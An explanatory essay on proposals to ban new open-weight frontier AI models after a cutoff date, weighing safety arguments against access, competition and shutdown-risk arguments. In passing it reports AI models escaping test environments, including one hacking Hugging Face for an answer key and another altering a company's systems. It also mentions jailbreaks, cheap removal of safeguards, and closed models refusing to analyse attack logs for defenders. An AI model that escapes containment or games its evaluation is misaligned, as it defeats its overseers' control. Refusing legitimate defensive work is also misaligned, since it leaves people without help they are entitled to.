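# Banning new open-weight frontier AI models after a set date, and publishing training methods instead

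## What would be banned and what would be published instead

A large AI model is a very big file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. A company that has trained a model can keep the file on its own machines and sell access over the internet, or it can put the file online for anyone to download, run and alter. A model with public weights is called an open-weight model.

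Some AI policy proposals would ban developers from publishing the weights of new frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The ban would start on a set date and would not affect earlier releases. One proposal, Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), would keep weights secret but require developers to publish their training methods. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. A government that takes up this idea has to decide separately whether the public gets the finished model and whether it gets the method for making it.

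### The parts of a model

Besides the weights, a developer has an architecture, training code, data, hyperparameters and reinforcement-learning environments. Some of these are much more useful on their own than others.

The architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and which parts process which input. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a "mixture-of-experts" with 2.8 trillion parameters. An engineer can tell from this that each piece of text passes through only a fraction of the network. Someone who has only the architecture can build an untrained copy of the model, which will run but produce gibberish. They can also estimate what the real model costs to run and try out the design at small scale.

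Training code is the program that feeds data to the model, measures its errors and adjusts its weights, often across thousands of chips. Someone who has only the code can train a small model on their own data, but training a large one also requires a large number of chips.

People can use training data to train another model. Outsiders can also use it to find out things that are otherwise very hard to check, such as whether the developer trained its model on private records or on the answers to tests where it later reported high scores.

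Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose for a training run, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. A list of them is nearly useless without the code and the data, but with both, it lets a reader skip many of the expensive trials that developers run to find good settings.

Reinforcement-learning environments are practice tasks with automatic marking, such as a programming problem with tests that the answer must pass, or a simulated office computer. The model attempts each task many times, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Unlike an architecture, an environment is useful to anyone who already has a working model, because they can use it to train that model further. Moonshot made its October 2026 model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in roughly this way. According to Maier, it has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training,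 in which Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, defines weights as the numerical parameters that fix how a model behaves. Of all the components of a model, they come closest to being usable on their own. Running them also requires the architecture, but a developer has to publish that with the weights or nobody could load the file. The other requirement is hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Even the compressed version is far too large for a laptop, but a company or university that rents servers could easily run it. Anyone with the hardware can run the model unmonitored, copy it, train it further and remove its refusals.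 They still would not know how to make the next model, because the weights do not reveal the training code or the full data.

### Three things called "open"

An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August defines open-weight models as those "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". This definition does not require developers to release data or training code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build something equivalent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied this information about the data. Fully open models do exist. Mozilla mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and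 released the weights, data and training code together.

Open-algorithm disclosure means publishing a model's architecture, training code and methods while keeping its weights secret. The AI Futures Project calls its strong version "total research transparency". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wants developers to "basically publish everything about how they train AI models". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, says that frontier companies must "open-source their algorithms", which can mislead because a model with secret weights is not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

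The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* would publish slightly less than "everything". It makes algorithms, code and documentation public but withholds the weights, significant fractions of the training data and some hyperparameters. Its lists don't mention reinforcement-learning environments, which are partly code and partly data, so they could be either published or withheld. This omission matters because of what Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

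| | Weights | Architecture and training code | Training data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Public | Architecture public, training code often not | Usually secret | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Fully open source | Public | Public | Public, or documented well enough to rebuild | The Swiss national model |
| Open-algorithm disclosure | Secret | Public | Partly secret | Plan A |

### Four prohibitions that share a name

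"Banning open-weight models" can mean a ban on training them, releasing them, hosting them or using them in business. Each version restricts different people and leaves different activities legal.

A training ban stops the developer from making the model. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* lists one as an option, "Shut it all down", under which governments would prohibit all AI research that needs large amounts of computing. This would end new closed models as well as open ones, and the AI Futures Project treats it as part of a rival scheme, Plan S. A training ban on only open models would be a strange law, because during training only the developer's plans distinguish a model whose weights will be released from one whose weights won't. Maier made a similar point about Kimi K3.1 Pro, remarking that "open-weight" described an intention until the weights were out.

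A release ban lets the developer train the model and sell access to it, and forbids only the publication of its weights. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, asked for such a ban in its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, and it is the nearest legal equivalent of what Plan A recommends. For example, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found the model on sale through Moonshot's online service on 23 October 2026, with a promise of weights by 4 November. A release ban in force from 1 November would have allowed the training and sales but stopped the upload, so the model would have stayed closed.

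A drafter would have to decide whether "hosting" means storing a model's weights for others to download, as Hugging Face does with Moonshot's, or running the model for paying customers, as cloud companies do. Under Plan A, the data centres that answer users' requests may run only models on an approved list. Unlike a release ban, a rule like that can restrict models that are already public. An older open-weight model missing from the list would remain legal to own, but its owner could not run it in those data centres. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* leaves open whether the list would include models that were public before the deal.

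Finally, a government could forbid companies to build products on open-weight models, whoever released them and whenever. Neither CFG nor the AI Futures Project asks for this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account by a blogger who contributed some of the writing, says that existing companies would go on training models under the plan and that business use would continue, with the models themselves confined to monitored data centres. (Some developers restrict commercial use of their open models through the licence. That is a private contract, and the developer can drop it at will.)

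### Why the rule has a date

A company can switch off a closed model, but it cannot recall published weights, because copies sit on machines it does not know about and work without any connection to it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes this loss of control as the starting point for any regulation. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that thousands of variants without safeguards already circulate. A ban on existing models would require the authorities to find every copy, so the drafters of these rules tend to set a cutoff date and exempt models released before it.

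The exemption for existing open models goes back at least to 2023, when the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was working on a proposal to license frontier AI. Critics objected that the proposal's definitions were too broad. A member of the group, giving a personal view, replied that it would exempt existing open models. The member said the aim was to keep the open frontier from advancing, and conceded that recalling models already in circulation was intractable. The member also acknowledged that the rule would burden developers outside the big labs who build on the labs' models.

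In its call to the Seoul summit of May 2024, CFG asked governments to prohibit the open-sourcing of any model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number in a training run is the usual measure of its size.) The text has no cut-off date and no exemption for earlier models, so the compute threshold alone determines which models are covered. CFG writes in an opening note that the threshold should rise once people come to regard the models above it as safe, and in the body of the text that it must come down periodically because better algorithms and hardware get more capability out of the same compute. Both adjustments make sense on their own, but CFG does not explain how a regulator would combine them.

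Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, on 9 July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI development, and superintelligence is put off until 2040. The plan's position on weights is "we recommend against publicly releasing frontier model weights", which appears in a passage about how the plan could be more open, reproduced in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. This is a recommendation rather than a ban, but the plan's security rules would have much the same effect as a ban, since they are meant to keep the weights from ever leaving guarded data centres.

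None of the passage, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* and the Center for AI Policy's 2023 reply gives a calendar date. In these proposals, the "set date" is in practice the day the law or treaty imposing the restriction takes effect. For the plan, that is the day the deal takes effect. The year 2029 comes from the scenario's timeline, which the AI Futures Project says it picked because a scenario needs one. It also says it would like to see something like the plan soon.

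The Center for AI Policy's member would have exempted old models because they cannot be recalled, but they could also be exempted because they are harmless. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter called for a ban on creating or deploying any new model, but would let widely deployed ones stay in service because they probably cannot contribute to a loss of human control. Another commenter in the same discussion questioned whether old models are harmless, because if developers must publish every new technique, somebody may use one to make an existing open-weight model dangerous. This objection doesn't affect the first reason, since the weights cannot be recalled either way. But it does mean that a cut-off date fixes only which models are public, and the capability people can get out of them may keep rising.

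### Kimi K3 and the gap in 2026

The idea became a live political question in the summer of 2026, probably because of Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, according to the investor Tunguz, one week after Plan A came out. By 28 July Anthropic and Nvidia had both opposed blanket bans, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In September Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Kimi K3 made the question pressing because it was both Chinese and close to the frontier. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models now come from China. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best publicly available closed models at its release.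 Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026 and was 93 days behind.

Raschka measures how far an open model lags behind closed ones by taking its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so a ban on American developers alone would not have changed the open frontier.

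Other measures mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, found an average of four months for the period from January 2026. Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from data on how long a task a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from the middle of the year, found four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. One would expect this difference if the developers of open models tuned them, deliberately or not, toward the public tests, which is a reason to treat three months as the low end. On cyber tasks, Hedlin cites a British government estimate of four to seven months. Some of the spread is due to timing, since the longer estimates predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka also points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't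 release, in which case comparisons with models on public sale understate the lag.

In Raschka's figures, the lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. A release ban would prevent the releases that shorten the lag. If a ban had taken effect worldwide on 3 December 2026 and nobody improved the best exempt model, that model would be 458 days behind a year later, or about fifteen months. People probably would improve it, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is itself an improved Kimi K3. How much the lag actually grew would depend on whether the law counted such a descendant as a new model.

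## The case for ending new open-weight frontier models

Supporters of a ban want open models to fall further behind, because they think some capabilities should exist only on machines that somebody can switch off. Their argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can recall weights after they are public.
2. Anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards, such as the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.
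3. The developer cannot see what people do with the copies, cut anyone off or fix a fault.
4. The best open-weight models keep getting more capable.
5. So at some level of capability, a single release could let someone cause harm that nobody can undo, such as a pandemic.

If this is right, releases have to stop before open models reach that level. The blogger Zvi summarizes the argument in a heading in *AI #179 Part 2*: "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He grants that someone could accept the danger for the benefits.

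### The controls a developer loses

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a company can do while it hosts its own model. It can monitor use, limit the number of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with downloaded copies. Suppose a customer of a hosted model asks, over several weeks, about each step of growing a dangerous virus. The company may notice the pattern, close the account and train the model to refuse the next person who tries. If the same person runs a downloaded copy on their own machine, the company can't see the questions.

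The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model, or a customer's access to it, in a crisis. As Zvi points out, open-weight models cannot have such a switch, and the bill in effect exempts them by covering only hosted models.

Releasing a model's weights also makes safety tests less useful. A developer tests one model, but other people then train it further, merge it with other models, compress it or connect it to tools so that it can act by itself, and they upload the results for still others to change. Toh and Jain argue that testing the original provides little evidence about the safety of these modified versions, since someone can strip the safeguards for a few hundred dollars. People can also strip the safeguards from some closed models if the developer sells a service for training them further, but the developer can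 then detect the attempt and close the account.

Other companies keep some control, because most people who want to run a model as large as Kimi K3 have to rent servers, and the owner of the servers could refuse them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, relies on this when he argues that a ban could reach the big cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face. But this control weakens as developers learn to fit the same capability into smaller models.

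### Facts and judgments in the argument

Nobody can recall released weights, because anyone can copy the files. Models' capabilities have risen steadily so far. Open models trail closed ones by roughly three to ten months, so within a year they will probably be able to do whatever closed models can do now. In the summer of 2026, Zvi expected open models to match Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking skills, on roughly that schedule.

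The claim that anyone can remove the safeguards is uncertain. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, writes that guardrails are "probably removable for all open-weight models". That is most plausible for refusals, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge it refuses to share. Developers can also try to keep that knowledge out of the model through their choice of training data. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, ranks this among the two most important techniques for managing the risk of open models, though it calls its ratings a best guess. *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter, describes a training method from Anthropic and the company AE Studio that gathers a model's knowledge of a subject such as virology into a separate part of the weights, which the developer can then remove. If methods like these withstand determined attackers,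 the claim that "nothing can fix this" will be wrong for at least some dangers.

The final step, that some release would be too dangerous to allow, depends on facts and also on how much risk people will accept. Toh and Jain have a notation that separates the two. They write X for the breadth of access to a model, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). R is the expected harm. It depends on the model's capability C, its autonomy A, the stakes D in the field where people use it, and the strength K of the controls, which falls as access widens. The widest access a regulator should permit is then

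B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max}

where R_max is the most harm the regulator will tolerate. The size of R is an empirical question. It turns on whether a stripped model really helps someone build a weapon, and on whether defences would stop the attack. No experiment can settle R_max. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about releasing it, because one would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in return for the benefits and the other wouldn't. Toh and Jain do not put numbers on R or R_max, so their formula cannot tell anyone whether a particular model is over the line.

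One can also accept most of this and reject a ban. *Beyond the Binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), agrees that nobody can recall released weights and that users can bypass the safeguards, but it rejects the choice between open and closed. In a separate article, CFG proposes tiers instead, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. Justifying a ban on all new frontier releases also requires the claim that nobody can be relied on to recognise the dangerous level before a model crosses it.

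### Why supporters want a date before a disaster

If a government bans new releases only after a disaster, the model that made the disaster possible stays public. A late ban on a dangerous drug or a faulty car still does a lot of good, because the authorities can pull the product off the market. A late ban on weights only prevents the next model, which might have been even worse. I think this is the best argument for acting early, and it assumes only that released weights can't be recalled.

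Zvi also expects governments to act only after a catastrophe, or at least after people get hurt. He sees support for this in the response to the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face to look for an answer key. By the time governments act, dangerous models could be on any number of private computers, and controlling them would mean watching the computers' owners. He argues that holding back the models in the first place would have left everyone much freer. This directly challenges opponents of a ban, who usually call it the authoritarian option.

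Rules written in a panic also tend to be bad. According to *Five Things*, the biosecurity group SecureBio wants policymakers to build trusted tests before a model becomes dangerous in biology, so that they don't have to improvise as they did with AI hacking. SecureBio is asking here for tests, not a ban, but the same reasoning favours deciding on any ban in advance.

A government could also act on test results, without waiting for a disaster or fixing a date. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, by the blogger Sophie, sets out four levels of US intervention. The first three would apply only if the government found that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk. Sophie would prefer safeguards to improve enough that none of the four is needed. Supporters of a fixed date can answer that tests may miss what others later turn a model into. But a date isn't directly tied to danger,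 so it could stop harmless models or come after the first dangerous one is released. It makes most sense to people who think that models will soon be dangerous and that the tests are poor.

### Different fears lead to different rules

The AI Futures Project worries that terrorists would misuse open-weight models. In the July interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that Plan A keeps weights secret so that terrorists who use the models through a company's service "can't undo the refusal training". Misuse by terrorists and other weak actors comes last on his list of five big problems. He thinks most of it is manageable, except for biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence. He hopes that refusals and heavy investment in defences will be enough to keep bioterrorism from being too bad.

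The AI Futures Project also fears covert projects, meaning hidden efforts to build advanced AI in breach of the US–China deal. With a copy of the best model, a covert project could avoid the cost of training its own and start using the model for research immediately. The AI Futures Project doesn't think a leak would necessarily be fatal, but it expects that secrecy will probably become necessary once models match top human experts. One of the plan's defenders wrote in an online discussion that the plan would still work without the ban.

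The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants to stop much more than open releases. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive terrorism and other misuse of AI. Their greatest fear is that AI systems will take control, which a model could do even if its developer never published the weights.

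MIRI's agreement restricts training, whether or not the developer plans to publish the result. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. This would end new open-weight frontier models as a side effect, because nobody could legally train one. Two open-weight models from 2025 exceeded the 10^24 limit: DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. The agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, so it conflicts with Plan A's idea of publishing new methods as developers find them.

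Toh and Jain propose three tiers of models and would close only the top one. Models for learning would have open weights, and people could use them anonymously. Models for research and business would be open or restricted depending on their capability. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through a monitored service. A regulator would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of these four ratings would decide the tier, so a moderately capable model could be placed in the top tier because it can run for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. Toh and Jain set no date, and they admit their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands.

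### Reviews that cannot block a release

Other supporters base their case on safety reviews. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models. It did not publish the text, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported a leak that the scheme excludes open-weight models. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

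MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" but thinks the exemption makes no sense. His example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse it from the tests that version 1.1 had to face. He also argues that mandatory reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban a model that fails. Without that power, a developer could still publish the weights of a model that failed its review.

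Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, but this is a weak answer because the developer of a closed model can catch them doing it. A better answer would be for reviewers to attack the safeguards first and then test what is left. Toh and Jain's safety rating already considers whether safeguards survive such an attack. This approach would bring MacCarthy closer to the ban he opposes, because if every frontier model became dangerous without its safeguards, all of them would fail review and none could be released with open weights.

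Zvi makes the same point about the FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, arguing that a law cannot both guarantee that anyone may always upload any open model and prevent the catastrophes such a model might cause. He reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with release only after the developer has reduced the risks. This would work like a ban on any model whose risks nobody can reduce, though Amodei does not call it one.

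### The models already in circulation

The hardest problem for supporters follows from their first premise, that nobody can recall released weights. If so, a ban would leave every earlier open-weight model in circulation, including Kimi K3, and people could keep removing the models' safeguards and improving them.

Supporters reply that a ban limits how bad things can get. Criminals would keep the models they have but would not receive a better one every few months, and defenders could use the time to fix software and prepare for biological attacks. Toh and Jain expect some weights to leak and some developers abroad to publish anyway, so they say their own scheme would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive without ending it. The reply works only if the best exempt model is below the dangerous level on the cut-off date and stays below it as people improve it. Supporters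 therefore have a reason to want an early date, since each new release before the ban makes the exempt models more capable.

MIRI's approach goes furthest toward preventing changes to old models. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the MIRI-linked book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts any new training of a pre-treaty model as "post-training" and prohibits it above 10^23 FLOP. Governments would have to report runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance. These limits could stop someone from making an old model much more capable through lengthy reinforcement learning, but they would do little to protect its safeguards. Researchers stripped the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200, which is enough to rent an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, for about 100 hours at two dollars an hour. By the draft's own figures, an H100 running at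 full speed would take about 2,800 hours to reach the reporting threshold. A larger model would cost more to strip, but someone could use nearly thirty times as much computing on it before anyone had to report it.

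## The case for keeping frontier weights open

Opponents of a ban can concede that published weights cannot be recalled, as they do in their best-known statement, an open letter of 24 July 2026. They argue that closed models have dangers of their own, that banning open models would make those dangers worse, and that honest users would lose more than criminals.

### The letter and its signatories

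Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the original version of a letter that 25 companies and organisations issued eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The signatories grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but reject prohibition. They argue that open weights let a startup or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers keeps prices down and customers from getting stuck with one supplier, and that security teams get models as capable as the ones attackers use. Finally, they say open weights keep society from relying on a few closed models, which they call "single points of failure" because a breach or a hidden fault in one could affect everybody.

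The letter doesn't mention a cut-off date or distinguish frontier models from lesser ones, which weakens the point about access. The signatories recommend keeping frontier-scale capability for frontier problems and using smaller, specialised models for everything else, and a ban on new frontier releases wouldn't affect those smaller models. But Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects AI later signed the letter, argues in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that businesses build on open models because they expect the models to keep improving. How much a ban would hurt such businesses depends on which models the law covers. If it allowed small models to get better, it would have little effect on most of them.

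The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The three leading sellers of closed models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were not among them. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence had drawn news coverage. On 2 August Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Amazon. Anthropic didn't sign and instead published its own position, which said it had never advocated a ban.

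### Do defenders need open models?

If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models about as good so they can find flaws first, rehearse attacks and respond to real ones. Closed models could do this work too, but they often refuse because a request to analyse an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. In July, after an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, commercial closed models refused to analyse the logs of the attack, so Hugging Face turned to open models it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

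Even critics of Chinese open models take seriously the concern that American defenders lack good alternatives. In 2026, two US House committees investigated American companies' use of those models. An aide told CNBC, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, that the committees were also asking whether defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones.

The best reply is that Hugging Face needed a model that wouldn't refuse, which doesn't have to be an open one. A developer can give vetted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic did roughly this when it offered Mythos to a small group of partners, and OpenAI has a similar programme. But a company in the middle of a break-in may not have been vetted, and a small hospital probably never will be. Vetted access could therefore replace open weights for defenders only if it were much broader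 and quicker than it was in 2026.

Open models also help attackers. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee (2026) describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Whether defenders gain more than attackers from the same model depends on the field. A software company that finds a flaw can send a fix to all its customers, but nobody can distribute protection against a new virus that way. The letter discusses only cybersecurity, while the supporters' worst case is a pandemic.

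The effect of a ban also depends heavily on where attackers would get their models. A worldwide ban would hold them back if they depend on open releases, and defenders would then have less to defend against, but if attackers can get into closed models, the ban would mostly take models away from defenders. Lambert notes that outsiders gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was still testing it with a small group. He also argues that if only the United States banned a model, criminals could still download it from elsewhere and only law-abiding users would go without. That is a good objection to a national ban but a much weaker one to Plan A, which would bind both the United States and China. Lambert himself thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, though he doesn't think one is close.

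### Who would control the closed models

If the best models exist only on a few companies' machines, those companies can decide who uses them, and so can a government able to pressure the companies. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration had started choosing which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. The White House had still not published its testing scheme in October, when Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

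Open weights limit how much control a company or an official can have over AI, because neither can take back a model that people have already downloaded. If an open model is only a few months behind the best closed one, nobody can get far ahead by keeping the best models to themselves. A ban on new open models after a set date would gradually remove this limit, as the open models released before the date fell further behind.

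In early 2026, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Opponents of concentrated power fear this sort of pressure, but Anthropic was able to refuse only because its models were closed. If it had published the weights, the department could have downloaded them and ignored the company's objections. Open weights take power away from developers, and some of it goes to whoever has the most computers, which in many countries is the government or a few cloud companies.

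Supporters of a ban can also reply that open weights spread the use of a model without spreading the ability to make the next one. The public gets a strong open model only if some company spends a fortune training it and then gives it away, and the company can stop doing so at any time. As for single points of failure, a thousand businesses that run copies of Kimi K3 all have the same hidden faults, and Moonshot can't send them a fix. Having many different models, open or closed, protects against a shared fault.

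### Models that nobody can switch off

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version for general use, had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would shut off both models for every customer because it saw no other way to comply. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

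The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company wrote that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. About two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls on Fable 5, and the company restored access worldwide.

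A business that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model in one evening, through no fault of its own. If it had been running downloaded weights on its own computers, an order to the developer could not have switched the model off. This seems to be the strongest argument for open weights, because it rests on something that happened and doesn't require guessing what attackers might do.

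Several replies weaken this argument without defeating it. One is that customers can use more than one supplier. Tunguz mentions in *The great segmentation* that OpenAI told Cursor, which makes a programming tool, that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November. Cursor answered that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, and Anthropic gave it more capacity. Having several suppliers works when one company cuts off a customer, but not if a government acts against the whole industry. Anthropic warned that the standard behind the June order would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied it to everyone.

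A ban with a cut-off date would also let anyone worried about losing access keep a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would be exempt, and use it indefinitely. That might satisfy a hospital that needs its system to keep working as it does today, but it would not satisfy a company whose competitors have the newest closed models, because the company would fall further behind every year.

Anthropic's own answer is a better law, which would let the government block unsafe models through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This would help American customers more than foreign ones. The June order was aimed at foreigners, and American organisations got Mythos back first. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in India has no say in American law and no strong reason to trust it, so the case for weights that nobody can withdraw is stronger outside the United States.

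Users of open weights still depend on a developer to release the next version. The House committees, which are particularly worried about Chinese suppliers, write that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company can keep the old weights, but replacing them after a few years may take months of work.

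Publishing weights can't protect honest users from a shutdown without also protecting dishonest ones. If officials had been right about Fable 5, being able to shut it off in an evening would have been very valuable, and they couldn't have done that if its weights had been published.

### Who makes money from a ban

A company that sells access to a closed model can charge more if nobody is giving away a similar one. Lambert accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that protect a company from competitors. Anthropic has led the campaign against Chinese developers for distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. It would gain a great deal if Washington shut those developers out of the American market. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and Axios noted that cheap open models could cut into their profits.

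The letter's signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits whenever more people run models. Lambert adds in a November note on *Interconnects* that Nvidia wants to avoid a market with a few giant customers, because they would design their own chips. Tunguz lists $26 billion that Nvidia has committed to its own open models and $13 billion for Hugging Face. 吕 (2026) describes the other signatories' interests in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out servers for open models and doesn't want to depend on one supplier. Meta can use free models to undercut its rivals' subscriptions. Most startups that investors such as Andreessen Horowitz fund could never afford to train a large model. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that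 self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

The late signatures of OpenAI and Google are weak evidence that the letter's case persuaded even companies with something to lose. The letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything, and both companies still sell mostly closed models.

A ban could still be a good idea even if it favours closed developers. Strict drug trials favour big drug companies, which can afford them, and most people still want drugs tested. Anthropic would profit from keeping models closed, but that doesn't make a model that could help someone start a pandemic any safer. The loss of competition is still a real drawback of a ban, whoever points it out, and it would grow as the exempt models aged. A government could reduce it, for example by making closed developers sell access to everyone on the same terms. That would deal with prices and favouritism, but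 customers still wouldn't have their own copy of the model.

### Lambert's six months

The June order alarmed people who work on open models. A week later, Lambert and Xu (2026) wrote in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that the government might go on to ban open models, on purpose or by accident. On 12 July Lambert predicted that the most likely step would be a ban or an indefinite delay for any open-weight model clearly more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and he expected the question to come to a head within six months. He reasoned that an open model would soon match Mythos and that frightened officials would respond with the controls they had just tried on closed models.

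He was right about the pressure, as Kimi K3 came out four days later and the administration considered restrictions. He was also right about the trigger. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an early version of Mythos.

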